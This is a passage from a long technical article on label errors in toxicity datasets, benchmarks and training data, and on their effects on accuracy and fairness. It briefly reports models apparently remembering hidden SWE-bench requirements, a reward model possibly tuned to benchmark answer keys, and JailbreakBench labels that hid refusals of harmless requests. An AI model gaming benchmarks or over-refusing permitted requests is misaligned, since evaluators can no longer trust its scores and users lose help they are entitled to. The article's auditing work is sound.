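A companion study had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings for each. Its AAE posts could include swearing and reclaimed slurs, and this time conservatives rated them more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The effect was larger for posts with the reclaimed form of the n-word. This suggests that annotators disagree about AAE mainly because of particular words, and much less because of its grammar or spelling.

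Hiring more Black annotators might improve labels for anti-Black posts a little, but these findings give no reason to expect much change for AAE. However, only about 13 percent of the 641 annotators were Black, and the correlations measure only how annotators differ from each other, so they would not show if everyone rated AAE too harshly. Asking annotators whether they understand the dialect would be more useful than asking their race.

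The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with the annotators' ratings of the 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings from annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings from the other annotators. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier had learned one group's view.

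### Why identity words become false signals of toxicity

A classifier can also learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Davidson and colleagues describe earlier research in which Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The comments in its training data often used "gay" as an insult.

This can happen even when every label is correct. Abuse makes up no more than about 3 percent of tweets, so finding it in a random sample is slow. Dataset makers instead search for words and topics that they expect to turn up abuse, as Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. Suppose 3 percent of all comments that mention "gay" are toxic, but a search for abuse collects 2,000 of these comments, of which 1,200, or 60 percent, are toxic. A classifier trained on the resulting dataset will treat the word as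 strong evidence of toxicity, and may label "I am a gay man" toxic because the sentence has no other words to outweigh that evidence.

The developer needs to add harmless comments that contain the word until it is about as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. Relabelling would not help here, since none of the labels are wrong. To test for the problem, an auditor can write sentences such as "I am a ___ man", fill the gap with different groups and compare the scores. Because the sentences differ only in the group's name, the auditor doesn't have to assume that different groups write equally toxic posts.

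Both faults can affect the same word. Annotators may mislabel friendly uses of a reclaimed slur, and a search for slurs may miss friendly posts that don't contain one. An auditor can tell the two faults apart by having people who use the word check a sample of the labels. If the labels are right and the classifier still flags friendly posts, the choice of examples is the more likely cause.

### When disagreement is an error

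Careful reviewers often disagree about whether a text is toxic, so whether a dissenting label is an error depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between *prescriptive* annotation, in which annotators apply one written standard, and *descriptive* annotation, in which they give their own opinions. A social media company that enforces a policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

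A test of how instructions affect agreement used 200 tweets from the smaller collection and three groups of 20 annotators. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 among annotators who were asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. It was only 0.15 among those given a short definition of hate speech without further guidance, so they seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

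Annotators for many toxicity datasets get about as much guidance as the group with the short definition. The dataset's makers give them a brief description of hate speech, collect a few labels for each text and store the majority label as though the definition had determined it. A developer then can't tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake, a different reading of the definition or a different opinion about what is hateful.

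With prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear, and both problems can be fixed. The rules may still be unfair, for example if they count every use of a reclaimed slur as hateful. But people can read written rules and object to them, which is much harder when the standard exists only in the annotators' heads.

In descriptive annotation, people can disagree because they hold different views, or because someone misread a post or clicked the wrong button. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask annotators for their reasons. For a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 items, explained each label and later judged whether each explanation was valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation probably made a mistake in the label, while one who stands by an explanation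 that others reject probably holds a different view.

Written rules may help models less than they help people. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tested fast classification models on English hate speech and found that giving them definitions did not reliably improve their results. It also warns that a test must distinguish between agreeing with existing labels and following the stated policy. A model that correctly applied a new policy could score badly against labels from annotators who followed an old one.

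### From majority votes to juries

Suppose five annotators label "I saw his ass yesterday". Three call it toxic, and the two who know the phrase call it fine. A majority vote stores the label "toxic" and discards the two dissenting answers. A *soft label* stores the proportions, which are 0.6 toxic and 0.4 fine. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of p, the loss on this comment is

$$-\log p \ \text{ for the majority label,} \qquad -0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p) \ \text{ for the soft label.}$$

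| Model's probability of "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model's toxicity score for the comment towards 1, while the loss with the soft label is lowest when the score is 0.6. A site that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would delete this one either way. But if the site only removed comments above 0.8 and sent those between 0.4 and 0.8 to a person, using the soft label could get the comment reviewed instead of automatically removed.

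Majority votes also make labels inconsistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that two sentences with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people rated them. If 60 percent of all available annotators would call each sentence toxic, a random panel of five would label a given sentence toxic by majority vote about 68 percent of the time. Two separate panels, each rating one of the sentences, would give them opposite labels about 43 percent of the time.

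Soft labels record the share of annotators who objected, but not who they were. A score of 0.6 looks the same whether the objections came from people who know the dialect or from people who weren't paying attention. Davani and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. Most of the network is shared, but each annotator has a small output layer that learns only from the comments they labelled. A developer can inspect the separate predictions before combining them by majority vote. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotions, this did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The variation among the predictions also tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

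This approach needs a lot of labels from each person. The 18 annotators in the hate speech dataset labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each, whereas a crowd worker may label only 20. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree and training on each group's labels. In its tests, this worked better than using majority votes. It also worked better than training one model per annotator, and took less computation.

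Predicting individual opinions is still hard. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) ran a competition on datasets about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. On irony, the best system got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, hardly better than the 31.6 percent from always guessing the most common answer. The leading system, which used a language model, improved a lot when given examples of a person's earlier labels but hardly at all when given demographic details, though nationality and ethnicity did help one smaller model. None of the datasets concerned toxicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well such systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

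Jury learning lets the operator choose whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. The operator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of these averages.

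Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries whose share of non-White people was 2.9 times that of the original dataset. These juries changed 14 percent of the classifier's decisions. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gave one answer for everybody.

A jury improves on a majority vote because it makes the choice of standard visible, whereas the majority depends on who happened to sign up for the work. But the jurors never see the comment. Their ratings are predicted, so an error that affects the predictions for all of them will affect every jury. The characteristics used to choose jurors also matter. For "I saw his ass yesterday", an operator would want jurors who know the phrase, but this dataset recorded race and not dialect. A jury with more Black members might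 not treat the comment any differently, since Black and White annotators rated AAE similarly in *Annotators with Attitudes*.

### Moderation systems and guard models in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests show that these problems persist. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave AAE text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Ratios of averages can exaggerate the difference between two low scores, so an auditor should also count how many harmless comments cross the threshold for removal. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for groups, such as "Blacks", "Jews" and "Gays". The services flagged too many posts that reclaimed a slur, argued against hate or used a dialect, and missed veiled hate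 that didn't name its target, especially against LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities.

The differences between languages can be even larger. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated moderation on Twitter with the best public models and the number of human moderators reported for each language. The simulated moderation prevented an average of only 24.5 percent of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages, and left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated". Part of the difference comes from staffing, which better labels would not change.

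Developers also use *guard models*, which check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its own guard model missed 22.2 percent of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6 percent in English, although the model had the best overall score in the paper's comparison across 17 languages.

In the most detailed comparison with native speakers, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models in 11 languages. Their written test cases were of two kinds: hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each system separated the two kinds. For native speakers, they averaged the shares of hateful and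 harmless statements that individual annotators labelled correctly.

| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

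In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55 percent of the harmless statements hateful, so the standard was low. The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages.

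The results also show why an auditor needs both error rates for each language. The word list missed every hateful Hindi statement because its Hindi words were in a different script, but it also flagged no harmless ones, so an auditor who checked only for wrongly flagged statements would have found no errors. PolyGuard made both kinds of error often in Arabic. It flagged 69 percent of the harmless statements, more than in any other language, and missed 16 percent of the hateful ones, compared with under 6 percent in every other language except Hindi.

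Measured error rates will differ somewhat between languages by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate were 10 percent in each of ten languages, a test with 100 statements per language would still show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages. They recommend about 200 statements per language to detect a language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect one that is 5 points worse.

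Two of the three researchers are executives of Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They argue that systems should judge messages by what they do instead of which words they contain. Tuteliq uses this approach, so the researchers have an interest in finding flaws in existing systems. They did not test Tuteliq's products, and they published their code and each system's outputs so others can check them. The test also somewhat disadvantaged the guard models, because they were built to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, while the statements came from tests of hate speech detection.

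The study doesn't show that labels caused the failures. The systems may have been trained on too little Arabic, on poor translations of English examples, or on too little Hindi in Latin script. To measure the effect of labels, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same Arabic posts, once with labels from native speakers and once with the labels developers now use, and compare the errors.

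## Correcting the test set before judging a model

In training, correct labels often outweigh a wrong one, but a wrong label in the test set counts in full every time someone scores a model. It doesn't change the model, but it misleads the people who choose between models or certify a model as safe.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 60 of them with wrong labels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
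| Right on the 940 sound items | 900 | 890 |
| Right on the 60 mislabelled items | 60 | 10 |
| Repeats the wrong label | 0 | 50 |
| Score on the test | 90% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 96% | 90% |

A buyer who relies on the score picks model B, which makes two and a half times as many mistakes as model A. B scores well because it reproduces 50 of the wrong labels, as a model might after training on labels from the same annotators.

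Each wrong label in a test set adds one item to a model's count of correct answers if the model repeats the label, and removes one if the model gives the right answer. A model's score can therefore differ from its true accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels, and the gap between two models can be off by at most twice that share. If 6 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that leads by more than 12 points must be more accurate, but B's lead of 4 points could reverse once the labels are corrected.

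### Ten benchmarks in 2021

Most early research on label errors concerned training data, but *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. The researchers flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, then showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. For the two largest datasets, they showed workers only a sample of the flagged items. Workers could choose the recorded label, the label the software suggested, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong unless at least three of the five workers chose it.

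Workers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged errors on average. The error rate across the ten datasets therefore averaged at least 3.3 percent. It ranged from 0.15 percent for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, or 5.83 percent.

These are minimum figures, because nobody had checked the unflagged labels. Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. They found errors in 41 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the others. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20 percent. But in more than half of the unflagged images with errors, the recorded label fitted the picture and so did another one, which makes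 the label incomplete, a milder fault than being false.

The errors hardly affected the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but correcting them nearly reversed the ranking on the images for which workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. None of the models had trained on these images, so the larger ones had apparently learned the annotators' habits and applied them to new pictures.

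To see when this would change the overall ranking, the researchers removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones, and scored the models against corrected labels throughout. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share rose by about 6 percentage points, from 2.9 to 9 percent. On CIFAR-10, a similar reversal happened after a rise of 5 points.

The simulation assumes that additional errors would resemble those already found. NASNet's fall may also be exaggerated, because a ResNet-50 network picked the suspicious images and suggested the new labels, which probably favoured models that make similar predictions. But such a bias can't explain why ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 itself. A company with noisier data than ImageNet has good reason to correct its test labels before paying for the larger model.

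### Hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

Many language-model benchmarks use an *answer key*, the answer recorded as correct for each question. MMLU, for example, is a long-standing set of multiple-choice exam questions. An audit of MMLU cited in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found enough wrong keys to change how the models ranked. Leading models now score above 90 percent on MMLU, so wrong keys could account for much of the difference between their scores.

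The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded to such high scores with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and their questions went to human reviewers only if leading models failed to answer them.

A filter that removes questions models answer correctly lets through questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 855 of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes those 855. If no model's answer happens to match a wrong key, all 50 bad questions are among the 145 that remain, and the error rate rises from 5 to 34 percent. Human reviewers then have to find the bad questions.

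The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29 percent of the answers in those two subjects to be wrong or misleading. The original reviewers, who missed many errors, had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

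Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted it repeatedly, and staff experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised group includes questions where only the worked solution was faulty, so the share of wrong keys is well below what a reader might infer from these counts. One question asked how often a model would accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, although an engineer might still defend the old one.

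The researchers then rescored the models on the questions without images. These are four of the results, in percent. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
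| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The models' overall ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the changed questions. The models also looked less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so part of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that the original answer key marked wrong.

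Some of the gain may come from the method of correction. Because models' answers were part of the evidence, the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also carried out the corrections and tested its own Qwen models on the corrected exam. The original exam was still widely used when Zhai and colleagues published their version, so a reader comparing two scores should check that both come from the same version.

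The same thing happens with images chosen for their difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to check about 5,000 images in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark. Accepting the judges' corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy above its original 42.5 percent, though no score could fall under this rule. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the best score rose by only 0.4 points because the judges missed almost all the errors a human annotator had found.

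### Tests that reject good code

Coding benchmarks usually use automated tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. The most common fault was that the tests checked for details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description.

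The 59.4 percent applies only to those 138 problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9. A much higher score would require lucky guesses or knowledge of the hidden requirements. OpenAI found signs of such knowledge. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

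OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the count was 249.

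Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The 80.3 percent score means the best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, and the model may also have guessed or remembered some hidden requirements.

An audit that covers only the problems a model failed, like the audit of SWE-bench Verified, won't find tests that are too lenient. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research showing that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the reference solution. Correcting only the items that models fail makes every model look better, including models that passed other items because of bad tests.

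### Questions that stronger models get wrong

When many models have answered the same questions, their answers can reveal suspicious keys. Stronger models should do better on a sound question. If the key is wrong, weak models may still match it by chance, while strong ones agree on a different answer. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They describe each question with a curve:

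$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

P is the chance that a model of ability θ matches the key. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how steep the curve is. The weakest models match the key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. The researchers fitted the curve twice for each question, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

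This flagged 874 questions, about 5 percent of those that could be analysed. GPT-5.4 reviewed the labels and judged 81 percent of the flagged ones wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3 percent of the rest. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models that produced the answers, so these figures could overstate how well the method works. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern, so a person still has to check the answer key.

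The share of items flagged was under 1 percent for a set of school mathematics problems, 14 percent for a set of knowledge questions whose makers had copied answer keys from an earlier benchmark, and 32 percent for a set of paired chatbot answers. The makers of the paired set had inserted an error into one answer and labelled the unaltered answer as better, even when it was so short that it was less useful.

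Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores other models' answers. On benchmarks of paired or ranked answers, it matched 78 percent of the keys flagged as suspicious, while similar models matched 38 percent. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its makers may have tuned it to do well on them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data aren't public, but either explanation is a reason to trust its high leaderboard score less.

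### Wrong labels in safety tests

Harmful answers are often rare in a safety test, so a few wrong labels can make a weak safeguard look perfect. Suppose a test has 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them harmful, and annotators marked 10 of the harmful ones as safe, so only 1 percent of the labels are wrong. A guard model that makes the same 10 mistakes flags the other 40 and gets a perfect score, although it misses a fifth of the harmful answers. A better model that flags all 50 appears to raise 10 false alarms.

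Real safety benchmarks contain wrong labels too. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) report finding some with their own moderation tool, which judges chatbot answers against written policies. They had an interest in the outcome, because changing a label to match their tool would improve its score.

Land and Bikel flagged 4 to 7 percent of the answer keys in their five sets of safety questions. But their method can't assess a question that every model answers the same way, so they had to leave out many safety questions. If the key and all the models wrongly treat an answer as safe, the question looks sound.

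Other faults come from the rules or software that assigned the labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined small samples from 24 benchmarks. In JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to manipulation, it found explicit refusals of harmless requests labelled "no refusal", which would hide a model's excessive caution. In a test of workplace gender bias, software had recorded the wrong gender as favoured in 65 of 79 positive cases.

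In medicine, a wrong answer key can reward a dangerous mistake. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited a set of medical calculations based on patients' notes. One question applied a correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. A model would get the point for using the wrong formula and lose it for declining to calculate. The study recommends keeping such questions and changing the key to "not available", so that the benchmark also tests whether a model declines to answer when it should.

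Checking every label before release is feasible for a small benchmark. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Two reviewers examined each record, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 of the detailed labels for the cause of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. Automatic filters had already removed some bad examples before this review. All five reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, so outsiders might have changed more labels. A developer could reasonably rely on the safe-or-unsafe labels while treating the harm labels with more caution.

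### What to recheck first

To choose between two models, an auditor should start with the items on which their answers differ. If both give the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. In the opening example, models A and B differ on at most 140 of the 1,000 items. Rechecking those would show that A is 6 points better, even though 10 wrong labels would remain.

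Certifying a single model is harder than comparing models, because its score matters and not only its lead. Checking a random sample of the test labels shows how far to trust that score. If reviewers find 18 wrong labels among 300 random items, the error rate is about 6 percent, give or take 2.7 points. In a safety test, reviewers should also read every item labelled safe that any model or filter flags as harmful. Some of the random checks should cover items where the label and all the models agree. Adebayo and colleagues found that wrong test labels distort results most for small groups, so these groups need more than their proportional share of checks.

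If many models have taken the test, checking the questions that nearly all of them got wrong is an easy way to find wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam. Land and Bikel also tried ranking questions simply by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 91.5 percent were mislabelled, compared with 95 percent when they used their curves. The curve method needs a good number of models. Of its top 100 questions, 98 percent were real errors with all 114 models, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with 7.

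Using one model to confirm suspected label errors is risky. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 pairs of chatbot answers in the test set of HH-RLHF, a dataset that records which answer people preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels wrong. At least two of three models agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. Much of the difference came from how strict each model was before calling a label wrong.

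Human reviewers should therefore make the final decision, preferably without seeing the recorded label or knowing which model gave which answer. They also need a rule for questions with two defensible answers, such as accepting both or dropping the question. The auditor should set this rule before rescoring so that nobody can choose it to favour a particular model. The auditor should then publish the original and corrected scores side by side.

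## Measuring how label errors change a model's accuracy and fairness

A developer can measure what faulty training labels do to a model by using a test set that people have checked. Some effects can also be calculated directly. Suppose a lender's model can't distinguish between loan applicants within each group, and 60 percent of each group repays. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50 percent. If clerks record a fifth of one group's repayers as defaulters, that group's recorded repayment rate falls to 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent, and a model that learns this rate rejects the whole group. If clerks instead flip a fifth of all labels at random, some defaulters are also recorded as repayers. The recorded rate is then 48 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent, and the model still approves everyone.

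### When flipped labels reverse a decision

Let p be the true repayment rate and b the share of repayers recorded as defaulters. The model learns (1 − b)p, so it wrongly rejects applicants when

$$0.5 < p < \frac{0.5}{1-b}$$

With b at 20 percent, this covers every applicant whose true chance of repaying is between 50 and 62.5 percent. The range widens quickly as b grows.

| Repayers recorded as defaulters | Decisions reverse for true rates between |
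|---|---|
| 5% | 50% and 52.6% |
| 10% | 50% and 55.6% |
| 20% | 50% and 62.5% |
| 30% | 50% and 71.4% |
| 40% | 50% and 83.3% |

The harm depends on how many people fall in the range. When the right answer is nearly certain, as with most photographs of cats, p is close to 1 and no decision changes until b reaches about 0.5. Lending, medicine and criminal justice have many borderline cases, so a much lower error rate can cause harm.

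Random label noise below 50 percent never reverses a decision made at a 50 percent cut-off, but it can at other cut-offs. If each label flips with probability e, the model learns (1 − 2e)p + e instead of the true probability p. A lender who requires a predicted chance of repayment above t therefore in effect requires a true chance above (t − e)/(1 − 2e). If t is 80 percent, flipping 10 percent of labels raises the true requirement to 87.5 percent. Flipping 20 percent raises it to 100 percent, so the lender approves nobody. When the cut-off is below 50 percent, noise lowers the true cut-off instead. With 10 percent of labels flipped, a clinic that intends to follow up patients above a 20 percent risk will follow up those whose true risk is above 12.5 percent.

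### Why networks tolerate random noise but not biased noise

Experiments on images gave deep networks a reputation for tolerating wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled images and added more with random labels. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a small network still classified 91 percent of clean test images correctly after training on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The 100 random labels include about ten for each of the ten digits, so adding the correct label gives the right digit about 11 labels and every other digit about 10. With enough images, the network can learn from that difference.

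In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, given unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible classifier if random errors affect less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 50 percent for two classes and 90 percent for ten.

Models need more data to tolerate more wrong labels. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) also found that tolerance depended on the size of the dataset. A classifier trained on all 1.28 million images in ImageNet's competition subset lost no accuracy when half the labels were wrong, but classifiers trained on only 10 or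 100 of its categories became less accurate.

These findings do not extend to the loan example. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the true class but never on the image, so errors could not concentrate on one kind of example. They also found that networks stayed accurate only while the correct label was the most common. In the loan example, one-sided errors cut the share of "repaid" labels from 60% to 48%, so "repaid" is no longer the most common label. Collecting more records with the same fault would only reinforce the model's incorrect estimate of 48%.

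In small datasets, errors that repeatedly favor the same wrong label can also do more damage than random errors, even when a large majority of the labels are correct. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used 2,818 examples to train a model that sorts customer messages. Changing 10 percent of the labels at random made no detectable difference, and changing 20 percent at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Changing 20 percent to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. They ran each condition once and used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

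### Random errors and small groups

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of random label errors on a small group. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with data on income, employment, health insurance, credit and online comments, with groups defined by sex or race. In one experiment, described earlier, they flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels. In another, they flipped training labels, retrained the models, and scored them all on the same unaltered test set.

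Again, calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. The changes for small groups were larger than with flipped test labels, and were already significant with only 5 percent of the training labels wrong. Uniform flipping corrupts the same share of labels in every group, so small groups probably changed more because they have too few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Some of the difference may also come from measurement error, because calibration estimates are less stable when a group has few test examples.

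In one experiment, training methods designed for noisy labels protected the majority group better than the minority. Adebayo and colleagues turned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into a two-class task and inverted some of the images to create an artificial minority of 30 percent. They tried three methods, including a loss function that limits the effect of wrong labels. Calibration for the majority stayed good until more than about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority got worse even at low error rates. A developer who adopts such a method should therefore check whether it helps each group.

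They also adapted influence functions to find the labels responsible. For training example j, the measure is

$$I_j = -\nabla G^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_y \nabla L_j$$

This formula replaces the test loss in the earlier influence formula with G, the metric of interest, such as one group's calibration error on the test set. The last term is now the change in example j's gradient as its label changes. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, this term is the example's features with their signs reversed. Changing a label therefore affects the group's calibration most when the example has extreme values of the features that the calibration depends on.

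To test the measure, the researchers flipped 10 to 30 percent of the training labels and examined the 50 examples it ranked highest. The measure found 10 to 40 percent more of the flipped labels than alternatives such as ranking by loss. The researchers then used it in a logistic regression task where a fifth of the labels were wrong. They flipped the labels of the top-ranked fifth of the training data and trained the model briefly on the relabeled data. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest group.

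This relabelling provably cannot worsen the group's calibration, but the proof applies only to losses with a single well-defined minimum, which excludes deep networks. The measure ranks labels by their effect on a metric, whether or not the labels are wrong. Flipping labels automatically based on this ranking could replace a correct label with a false one that improves the score, so a person should check each label first.

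### Seven percent biased noise against forty percent random noise

Jackson and colleagues made the broadest comparison of random and biased errors, using 15 tabular datasets with between about 2,000 and 4 million rows. They scored 22 models by accuracy and by AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The results here are averages across datasets for four of the models. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it, and the robust version uses a loss function designed for noisy labels.

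| Model | Accuracy, no added noise | Accuracy, 30–40% random noise | AUC, no added noise | AUC, 30–40% random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient boosting | 85.4% | 84.3% | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| FT Transformer (13 datasets) | 85.1% | 84.0% | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| ResNet | 83.8% | 82.0% | 81.0 | 76.9 |
| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 78.1% | 78.3 | 71.8 |

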